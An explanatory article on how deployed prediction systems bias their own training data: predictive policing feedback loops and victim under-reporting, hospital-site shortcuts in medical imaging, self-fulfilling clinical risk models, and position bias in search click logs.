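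Ensign and colleagues also assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. But officers may search people more often in one neighbourhood than in another. Suppose crime is equal in both districts, but officers search twice as hard in A and find twice as much there. The correction would then send A two-thirds of the patrols, because it adjusts for the number of visits but not for what officers do on them. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovery and reporting no longer follow the true crime rate.

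Finally, patrols in the urn model deter nobody, although real patrols are sent to prevent crime. Mohler and colleagues estimate that patrols based on PredPol's forecasts reduced crime in Los Angeles by an average of 7.4%. If officers on a street discourage burglars, fewer victims there will call the police, so the street's crime count will fall and the next patrols will go elsewhere. This would counteract the feedback loop. For drug possession, extra patrols may prevent some offences but will also discover many that would have gone unrecorded, so recorded crime can rise while actual crime falls. The balance between the two effects depends on the type of crime and on what officers do when they arrive, neither of which can be learned from the urn model.

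## Bogotá, Baltimore and Los Angeles: tests of the policing feedback loop

In response to the Oakland simulation, PredPol's developers said that most place-based systems rely on crimes that victims report. That answers the criticism only if victims report crimes at similar rates everywhere and patrols don't change those rates. Researchers have examined both conditions in simulations of Bogotá and Baltimore and with data from real patrols.

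### How often victims report crimes

Surveys in which people describe crimes they have suffered, including unreported ones, measure crime independently of the police. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a 2018 national survey in which American victims had reported 63% of robberies, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Older victims and women report more often. Race and poverty have less predictable effects. In one American study, Black victims of Black attackers reported 44% of assaults, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations of victim and attacker. Another study found that people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods reported fewer simple assaults, but not fewer robberies.

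Police conduct can also change these rates. In Milwaukee, residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crimes after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

A victim's call doesn't always produce a record either. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where the police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to make reports. Both leave a gap in the data, but surveying victims about whether they called the police would reveal only the reports that were never made.

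An unreported crime is missing from every district's count, rather than counted in the wrong district. But a police force has a fixed number of patrols, so when one district's count falls, patrols move from there to other districts.

### Bogotá: patrols follow the reports

Every six months, Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents, asking whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%. Multiplying these rates by each district's population roughly shows how much police records would distort a comparison of districts.

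| District | Victims in six months | Share who reported | Victims who reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 90,400 | 13% | 11,700 |
| Bosa | 87,500 | 26% | 22,800 |
| Kennedy | 141,500 | 28% | 39,600 |

Usaquén had slightly more victims than Bosa but only about half as many reports.

Akpinar and colleagues used the survey to build a simulated city in which they knew about every crime:

1. They generated crimes across the map with the same kind of model that PredPol uses.
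2. In each district, they kept enough of these crimes to match its population and its share of victims. These were the true crimes.
3. They then kept a random sample of the true crimes, using the district's reporting rate. These were the police records.

The researchers trained one model on all the crimes and another on the records. Each day, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime. The model trained on all the crimes picked about the right number of squares in every district. The one trained on records picked only 20.4% as many as it should have in Usaquén, and 126.1% as many in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a square in Kennedy for this model to pick it.

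A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the errors came from the data rather than PredPol's formula. The districts that lost patrols included Usaquén, one of the wealthiest in Bogotá. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that its low reporting rate may partly reflect its large share of burglaries and thefts, which victims may consider less serious.

If the reporting rates are known, the obvious correction is to divide each district's predictions by its rate. This brought the number of squares picked in most districts closer to the correct number, but they were often the wrong squares. For example, suppose one square in Usaquén has 20 crimes, another has 10, and each crime has a 13% chance of entering the records. About a third of the time, the square with 10 crimes will have at least as many reports as the one with 20, and dividing both counts by 0.13 doesn't change their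 order.

The correction also depends on how the survey assigned victims to districts. It grouped them by where they lived, but the simulation applied their answers to crimes committed in that district. If someone from Kennedy is robbed in Usaquén, their answer counts towards Kennedy's reporting rate. Akpinar and colleagues recommend asking victims where the crime happened as well as where they live.

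This simulation had no patrols, so it contains no feedback loop. It shows that victims' reports alone can send patrols to the wrong districts, and that the error will persist as long as the reporting rates differ.

### Baltimore: a fairer forecast that deteriorates faster

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, did include patrols. They used Baltimore's real crime records and distributed 40 or 400 simulated officers among its neighbourhoods every day for 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in the same neighbourhood, so three officers had an 87.5% chance of detecting it. The next day's forecast used the detected crimes and, in half the settings, a random 40% of all crimes to represent victims' reports.

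The researchers compared PredPol's method with traditional hot-spot mapping, which turns past crimes into a smooth map of crime density. One version of the mapping used the past month's crimes, and the other used a longer history, similar to PredPol's. They ran each method in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, whether victims reported crimes, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

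Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods, as measured by average share of officers in five settings and by officers relative to crime in six. But its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. PredPol's bias also grew fastest by most of the study's measures. On the last day, the longer map was the most accurate method in six settings, although a single day's result could easily be due to chance.

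Semsar and colleagues call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of crime. Which neighbourhoods were over-policed depended on the crimes in the data. When the data included only aggravated assaults, nine of the ten neighbourhoods most often over-policed were Black, including Sandtown-Winchester, and the tenth was Downtown. When the data included all crimes, PredPol mostly over-policed White neighbourhoods such as Mount Vernon and Canton. A city therefore can't assume that its system will have the racial bias that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

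The simulation treats the crimes in Baltimore's database as the only ones that happened, so it can't be used to identify a neighbourhood where people have stopped calling the police. It also gives every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate, which excludes the problem in Bogotá, where reporting rates vary by neighbourhood. Its officers, like the one in the urn model, never deter crime.

### Los Angeles: two maps drawn from the same records

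Field trials can show how real officers respond to a forecast. From November 2011 to January 2013, the Los Angeles police tested PredPol's method for a total of 510 days across three divisions. Each day, an algorithm and a police analyst separately made patrol maps, each with 20 boxes, and Mohler and colleagues picked one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and the researchers did not tell officers that there were two kinds.

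The trial aimed to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars. With the usual amount of patrol time, these crimes fell by 7.4% on days when patrols had the algorithm's map and by 3.5% on days when they had the analyst's, and only the first result was statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, calls the difference between the two significant. But Brantingham and colleagues, who included two of the trial's researchers, wrote in 2018 that the estimates were too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts. The trial is therefore better evidence that patrols on the algorithm's map reduced crime than that they prevented more crime than patrols on the analysts' maps.

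Brantingham and colleagues then compared arrests and found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days, but police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes. The algorithm probably caused most of this increase by choosing boxes with more crime, since arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% versus 14.9%).

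Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and served as directors, so an independent analysis would be valuable. However, the random assignment of days limits how much anyone could have biased the comparison.

A bigger limitation is that officers patrolled boxes on both the algorithm's days and the analyst's days. If the police records exaggerated crime in a Latino neighbourhood, the algorithm and the analyst could both have sent officers there, and the comparison would have found no difference. The experiment also had no separate area in which a feedback loop could build up. The algorithm's data included crimes recorded on the analyst's days, so whatever the patrols added to the records went into the same database and affected both sets of forecasts.

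The arrests suggest that if a force trained its model on arrests, the algorithm's boxes would supply about twice as many new records as the analyst's, much as in the Oakland simulation. PredPol avoided that particular problem by using crime reports.

### What a patrol box does to the records

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compares boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes they were not told to patrol. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol supplied 24 boxes per district for each shift. On 20 November 2019, the police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes used for the forecast, which changed the boxes on the officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old set of boxes, but officers no longer saw them.

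Jabri could therefore compare the old boxes, while they were on the map, with boxes chosen in the same way after the change. The analysis adjusted for each location's usual level of crime, its recent crimes, and the new boxes that officers patrolled instead. The comparison depends on nothing else having changed in the old boxes at about the same time, because the boxes officers saw were not chosen at random.

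| Type of record | Change per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | −2.9 | 9.3 |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 | 1.7 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, though the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to about 60%. The total for each box and its eight neighbours also fell, which suggests that crime did not move next door. The increase in traffic incidents was only marginally significant.

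These figures measure the effect of patrols on the records, which is the first half of a feedback loop. The second half is built into PredPol, which uses the records to choose the next boxes. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the forecast uses. Patrols reduce serious crimes in a box by more than they increase calls about gunfire, so a forecast that combined the two would tend to rank the box lower, and the loop would correct itself. A forecast based on traffic offences could do the opposite. Before the change, this jurisdiction's forecast used several serious crimes together with gunfire calls, but not traffic incidents.

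The extra gunfire calls may have come from officers who heard the shots themselves, or from residents who were more willing to call with police nearby. If residents made them, even reports from the public depend partly on where police patrol, which matters to the argument about victims' reports.

Jabri also found differences in arrests by race. In and around the patrolled boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell by about two-thirds relative to Jabri's estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Arrests of Black people rose by about a quarter, though this rise was not statistically significant. The difference between the two changes was significant (p = 0.019) and came mainly from the fall in white arrests. For traffic incidents, arrests of Black people rose disproportionately (p = 0.047). There was no clear racial difference for serious property crime.

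This is consistent with the Los Angeles result. Brantingham and colleagues tested whether the algorithm's map led to different arrests from an analyst's map, while Jabri tested whether being on the map at all made a difference. Patrols could widen a racial gap in arrests by the same amount under both kinds of map, and the Los Angeles comparison would then show no difference.

Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the estimates measure the effect of putting a box on the map, whether or not officers went there. Neither study could count unrecorded crimes. Recorded crime will fall by less than actual crime if patrols encourage victims to come forward, and by more if patrols frighten them away. To separate changes in crime from changes in reporting, a police force could assign different forecasting methods to different areas for a year or more and survey residents about what crimes they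 had experienced and where.

### Records of crimes that never happened

All these studies assume that a recorded crime took place. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) collects cases in which the police recorded crimes that had not happened or deliberately kept real ones out of the data. In New York, officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, and some precinct commanders tried to keep the count of serious crimes low by going to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints.

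A false record is a different problem from a misallocated one. When software records a robbery in the wrong district, an analyst can correct the address so that the robbery counts in the right one. A record of planted drugs may have the right address, but the crime it describes didn't happen. Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which corrects for how often police visit each district, would weight the false record as if it were real.

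Police can also misclassify a crime while recording its location correctly. The Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error came to light in 2015, after the department had begun working with PredPol, but Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that these records entered PredPol's system. They would not have affected the forecasts in the Los Angeles trial, which covered only burglary and car crime.

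Richardson and colleagues examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive systems while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or illegal policing. In nine of them, records from the period of misconduct were available to the systems, but police secrecy often made it impossible to establish whether the systems used those records. The strongest evidence of use came from Chicago.

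It is unclear how much false data it takes to change a forecast. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation in which Brantingham removed or added up to 20% of crimes. Removing crimes had little effect on the model's parameters unless the share was large, but adding 10% changed them noticeably. Even if false records from a single precinct were a tiny share of the city's data, they could change which boxes rank highest in that precinct.

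Akpinar and colleagues note that the case studies by Richardson and colleagues mostly concern systems that predict which *people* will be involved in crime. The law can treat these differently from forecasts about places. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but the ban doesn't cover forecasts of where crimes will happen. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned both kinds of predictive policing in 2020.

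### Searching the records for their own gaps

Few cities have a survey as detailed as Bogotá's. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, propose a method that needs only crime records. They divided Mexico City into 1,058 hexagonal areas and tested the method on 1.86 million records from 2016 to January 2025.

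The method describes each area by the hours and days of its crimes, the types of crime, the delays in reporting and other patterns. A neural network uses these descriptions to find the 32 areas most similar to each one, often on the other side of the city. The program then compares the area's pattern with the average of those 32 and scores how much it differs. The researchers suggest investigating the areas with the top 5% of scores, which in Mexico City meant 53 areas. The five highest scores all belonged to areas with fewer recorded crimes than their peers. One in Milpa Alta, on the southern edge of the city, had 33 recorded crimes, when 60 would be expected from the comparison.

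Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove under-reporting. An area may differ because it has a market, few residents or an unusual police station. The method can also miss under-reporting if similar areas all under-report in the same way, since each would look normal beside the others.

Small numbers may be an even simpler explanation for the highest scores. The researchers excluded areas with fewer than 30 records, and the top five had 32 to 45. Spreading 33 crimes over the 24 hours of the day will produce an irregular pattern almost anywhere. The ranking changed little when the researchers used 10 to 45 similar areas instead of 32, but that doesn't address this concern, because the area's own records stayed the same. A better check would be to repeatedly draw 33 crimes at random from a busy area and see how often the sample scores as high.

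## Hospital records: models that learn the ward instead of the disease

Hospital data usually record the correct place. A chest X-ray listed under a hospital was almost certainly taken there, whereas a patient's home address may not be where they caught an infection. But hospitals and wards receive very different patients, so the place can be a good predictor of disease. Even when the records are correct, a model can learn to recognise the ward instead of the illness.

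### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

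Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its images came from portable scanners used for people too ill to go to the radiology department. But labelling probably added to the gap, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia whenever the radiologist reported it as possible, a looser standard than the other two sources used.

One network learned to identify which hospital system an image came from, and was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. A metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but most parts of an image were enough on their own to identify the system. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and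 that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

They used the AUC to measure how well the networks detected pneumonia. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Trained on | New images from the same source | Images from elsewhere |
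|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The model trained on both sources did well on the mixture because it could distinguish Mount Sinai images from NIH images. When the researchers tested it on each source separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one source. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the mixture came from Mount Sinai, compared with about one in five of the other images, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using only their source, gives an AUC of 0.861.

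To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, each drawn half from one source and half from the other. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the two sources changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the mixture | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
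| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unequal the split, the better the model did on the mixture, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The unequal splits may have made the models worse there, but this is less certain because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the uncertainty ranges of its five scores overlap.

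### Current imaging models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find the same weakness in newer models and other kinds of images. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) blacked out everything except the heart and lungs in X-rays from four large public datasets. A network could still identify the dataset about 99% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given only the organs' outlines, it was right about 89% of the time, so cropping out the corner markers doesn't solve the problem.

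Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of the same four datasets and tested them on the others. One network had an average AUC of 0.879 for six labels on images from the Boston hospital that supplied its training data, and 0.501, no better than guessing, on images from Stanford. The same software had labelled both datasets, so a difference in labelling programs can't explain the fall. But the fall is much larger than any in Zech's study, and differences in how the two datasets were prepared may partly explain it. AUC fell less between other pairs of datasets. For the same kind of network trained on Spanish images, it fell from 0.944 to 0.814 on images from NIH.

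Many recent systems build on *foundation models*, which developers train on very large collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. In pathology, the images show stained slices of tissue, and their colours vary with each laboratory's dyes and scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten such models on tissue from five medical centres. Using the output of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time and the type of cancer 83%.

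They also examined cases where a classifier confused breast and colon cancer. The classifier compared each image with the most similar ones it had seen. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of the images that misled the classifier would have come from the same centre as the patient's image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the most similar misleading images came from that centre.

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applies the logic of Zech's experiment to whole slides. As the researchers tied the diagnosis more closely to the medical centre in the training data, most systems performed substantially worse. CONCH and KEEP, two foundation models trained on both text and images, held up well on breast cancer.

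Better training data may not stop models from encoding which hospital made a brain scan. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that even untrained models preserve this information, because it is already strongly present in the scan.

### Removing the hospital from the image

If pneumonia is made equally common at each site, as in the third row of Zech's experiment, recognising the hospital no longer helps a model predict the disease. But this balancing means discarding data, and developers can balance only the differences they know about. A set balanced between Mount Sinai and NIH could still have more pneumonia on Mount Sinai's wards than in its emergency department, and the researchers noticed that the two used different scanners only after the network had learned to tell them apart.

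Developers can also try to remove the hospital's signature from the data. For slides of stomach tissue, *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) describes subtracting each hospital's average from the numbers that represent its slides. This lowered a classifier's accuracy at naming the hospital from 91% to 71%; always guessing the most common hospital would give 52%. A stronger method lowered it to below 60% but did not improve the diagnosis. If one hospital really does have more of the disease, its average includes part of the disease's appearance, so subtracting that average may also remove signs of the disease.

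*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training made every pathology model tested less sensitive to which medical centre an image came from, with little loss in its ability to distinguish tissue types. Earlier corrections were less successful. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 models and found that performance still dropped between centres after both the colours and the models' output were adjusted. For brain scans, removing the signature can also make a model worse at outlining structures.

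Testing at a hospital that supplied no training data exposes this kind of shortcut, and developers can then adapt the model with local images. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports that this closed much of the gap in Thailand. But some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to find the tube instead of the collapse. It might pass a test at any hospital and still miss the patients it should find in an emergency department, because they don't have a tube yet.

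A stricter test compares patients who seemed equally likely to have the disease before anyone took an X-ray. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, estimated that likelihood from earlier discharge summaries. Models tended to do worse among patients who already seemed likely to have the disease, which an average score across all patients would hide.

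### A blood test at four in the morning

Laboratory results also carry information about the hospital's routine. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how 272 common tests related to three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjustment for age, sex and race, simply having the test ordered was associated with survival for 233 of them (86%). Most of these tests were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22 were associated with a lower risk, including cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups.

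The researchers then compared the predictive value of each test's result with that of its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test. Timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests where either one improved the prediction.

Of the patients whose white blood cell count was normal in a test at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 p.m., even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient, so the hour of the test reflects what they saw at the bedside. Whether the patient was in hospital or visiting a clinic explained only part of the difference.

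The timing of a test helps a model predict survival because it reflects a doctor's worry, which contains information that may appear nowhere else in the record, but it can't guide treatment. If the hospital moved all its 4 a.m. tests to the afternoon, the model would predict better survival for the same patients, even though none of them would live longer. The model would also fail at a hospital that tests everyone before morning rounds.

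Researchers can also mistake hospital routine for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of intensive-care patients that scientists first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that the rhythm arose at least partly because staff tested sicker patients more often. Excluding people with few results makes this bias worse. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) reported that severely ill patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones, so a study that requires plenty of data will select mostly sick patients.

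### When treatment makes the alert look wrong

Once a hospital starts using a model, the model's alerts can change the outcomes that later models learn from. Suppose an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early, and the patient recovers. The record then shows a high predicted risk followed by a good outcome, just as it would after a false alarm. A successful alert therefore looks unnecessary in the records, whereas police patrols record crimes that seem to justify sending them.

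Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive with a certain warning sign. Without early treatment, 300 of them deteriorate, and with it only 100 do. The hospital trains a model on a year of records from before the alerts began. The model sends an alert when the predicted risk is 15% or more, and every patient with an alert gets early treatment. At the end of each year, developers retrain the model on that year's records alone.

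| Year | Predicted risk | Alerts and early treatment | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 300 |

The second year's prediction of 10% is correct for patients who receive early treatment, but the hospital uses it to decide that these patients don't need early treatment. As a result, 200 more people deteriorate every other year.

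Keeping all the old records slows the cycle without ending it. The average risk in the data falls to 20% after one year of alerts, 16.7% after two, 15% after three and 14% after four, so the alerts stop in the fifth year. That year's bad outcomes bring them back. In the long run, the hospital has no alerts in one year out of four.

According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), theorists have studied repeated retraining: Perdomo and colleagues examined when a model's performance stabilizes over successive deployments, and Liley and colleagues also examined the effect on outcomes. The model in this example can't stabilize, because no prediction stays true once the hospital acts on it. If the model predicts a 30% risk, the hospital treats the patient and the risk is 10%, but if it predicts 10%, the hospital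 doesn't treat the patient and the risk is 30%.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a single deployment in which doctors give a treatment only to patients with a good forecast. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it was helping.

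As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, the figures are 60 and 20. Under the new policy 20 more people die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

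Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that, in their setting, a model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment benefits both groups of patients and the hospital gives it only to the group with a good forecast. A rise in AUC accompanies worse outcomes for the group with the poor forecast if the hospital used to treat everyone, but better outcomes for the group with the good forecast if it used to treat nobody.

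A hospital can also make the opposite mistake. In the early-warning example, treatment brings high-risk patients' rate of deterioration closer to everyone else's, so the AUC falls. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was preventing 200 deteriorations a year.

Another common check is *calibration*, or whether events happen as often as the model predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment made no difference. A useful model must therefore lose its calibration, but so does the harmful radiotherapy model, which predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive when only 20% now do. To tell the two apart, the hospital has to check whether patients are doing better or worse than before, and even that comparison can mislead if something else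 changed at the same time.

These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. They show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in real hospitals.

Retraining can't correct a model that has stopped a treatment altogether. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model excludes stem-cell transplant recipients from ECMO because few of them survived in the past, the hospital will never learn that improvements to the machine could now save more of them. Some of the excluded patients would have died even with ECMO. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, but the hospital's records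 show a death in both cases.

### Recording the treatment

Developers could try to correct this by recording who received treatment and training the model to predict what would happen without it. In the alert example, this fails at first because every patient with the warning sign was treated, so the new records have no similar untreated patients to compare them with. The developers would have to rely on records from before the alerts.

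If doctors ignore some alerts, a model can learn from untreated patients, but those patients are unlikely to be typical. Suppose doctors treat 800 of 1,000 patients and leave out 200 who look well. The 200 have a 10% risk of deteriorating, and the 800 have a 35% risk, which treatment cuts by two-thirds to just under 12%. In the records, treated patients then deteriorate slightly more often than untreated ones, as if the treatment did nothing. A model trained on these records would put the risk without treatment at 10%, when the true average is 30%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that predicting the effect of treatment requires either large, detailed randomised trials or data that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Hospital data seldom include a doctor's impression that a patient looks well.

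Another proposal, in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would have kept the alerts on in the example, but it leaves the model less data to learn from. As more hospitals use such models, unaffected records will also become older and rarer.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Such a trial randomly assigns which doctors or other caregivers can see the model's predictions. Comparing the two groups' patients shows whether using the model helped, regardless of how its AUC changed. The group without access also provides records that the alerts did not influence. These trials are not always feasible. Each retrained model may also lead to different treatment decisions, so a good result for the first version doesn't guarantee that the next one is safe.

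## Clicks in search and recommendation logs: the system's own choices in its data

Search engines and shopping sites keep a *deployment log*, a record of what a system did in use and what followed. For each visit, the log typically lists the results on the page, their order and which ones the user clicked. Companies train new ranking models on these logs because clicks are plentiful, and are faster and cheaper to collect than expert judgments of each result. But an earlier ranking program chose the order, and people click more on results near the top. The order of the page therefore affects the data much as a doctor's decision to order a blood test at 4 a.m. affects medical data.

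The log accurately records each click under the item the user clicked, but the item's slot on the page also helped cause the click. If a model uses click rate to measure an item's quality, that measure includes the effect of the slot. This error is called *position bias*.

### Separating the item from its slot

The simplest model of a click multiplies two chances:

chance of a click = chance that the user sees the item × relevance

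Here, *relevance* means the chance that a user who sees an item will click it. Suppose item A is more relevant than item B, but the old program put A in a slot that users see only a quarter of the time.

| Item | Chance that the user sees it | Relevance | Click rate in the log | Click rate divided by chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| B | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

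In the log, B looks more than twice as good as A. Dividing each item's click rate by the chance that users saw it corrects the order and puts A first.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) presents a ranking method built on this correction. It weights each click by one over the chance that a user sees its slot, the same Horvitz–Thompson weighting used for police patrols. The method uses only the clicks, so it doesn't need to determine whether an unclicked result was irrelevant or unseen.

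To test it, they simulated clicks on search results that people had already rated for relevance. The simulated users saw the first result every time, the second result half the time, and the tenth result a tenth of the time. About a third of the clicks were on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the corrected method approached the performance of a model trained on all the human ratings. The uncorrected method barely improved, because each new batch of clicks had the same bias.

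With few clicks, however, the uncorrected method did better, because the correction gives large weights to clicks in rarely seen slots, and a few accidental ones can distort the ranking. Capping the weights reduced this problem. Underestimating how often users see the low slots could do more harm than overestimating it, which was tolerable.

In the model, the slot affects only whether people see an item. But some people may click the top result because they trust the search engine to put the best one first. Dividing by the chance of seeing the slot does not remove this *trust bias*, although Joachims and colleagues say their model can be extended to include it.

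### How a system can measure the effect of its own choices

The correction depends on knowing how often users see each slot. The program can estimate this by moving the same item between slots at random. Suppose the usual top result gets a click on 40% of visits in the first slot, and on 10% when the program moves it to the fifth. The item is the same, so users must see the fifth slot about a quarter as often as the first. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every slot's chance of being seen by the same number would not change the ranking.

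For seven days, Joachims and colleagues had a live search engine for scientific articles swap the top result with one at a random rank from 1 to 21. They estimated that users saw the result at rank 21 about 12% as often as the one at rank 1. They then trained a model on ordinary clicks from the same site, recorded without swaps, and report that it substantially improved the search results.

Other experiments have changed the order of results to varying degrees. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* describes a method that swaps pairs of results and tests it on a search engine covering about 350,000 academic articles. In *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011), a commercial search engine randomly shuffled its top four results for a week and logged which of the 24 possible orders it showed in each of 399,880 search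 sessions.

The effect of position can be much smaller between neighbouring slots. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search advertising in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average click rate.

A program that makes random choices can also log the probability of each one. Suppose a site has 1,000 visits and puts A in the top slot on a random 10% of them, with B below it. Those 100 visits produce about 30 clicks on A and 5 on B. Multiplying these 35 clicks by ten gives an estimate of 350 clicks if A were always on top, compared with 275 if B were. Nobody has to estimate how often users look at each slot, because the program set the 10%. However, random choices give some visitors a worse page, so companies usually want to keep these experiments small.

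If the system's choices never vary, their effect cannot be estimated from the log. Suppose item A always appears in the same slot and has a click rate of 0.075. Its relevance could be 0.3 if users see the slot a quarter of the time, 0.15 if they see it half the time, or 0.075 if they always see it. More visits with A in the same slot would not help to tell these cases apart.

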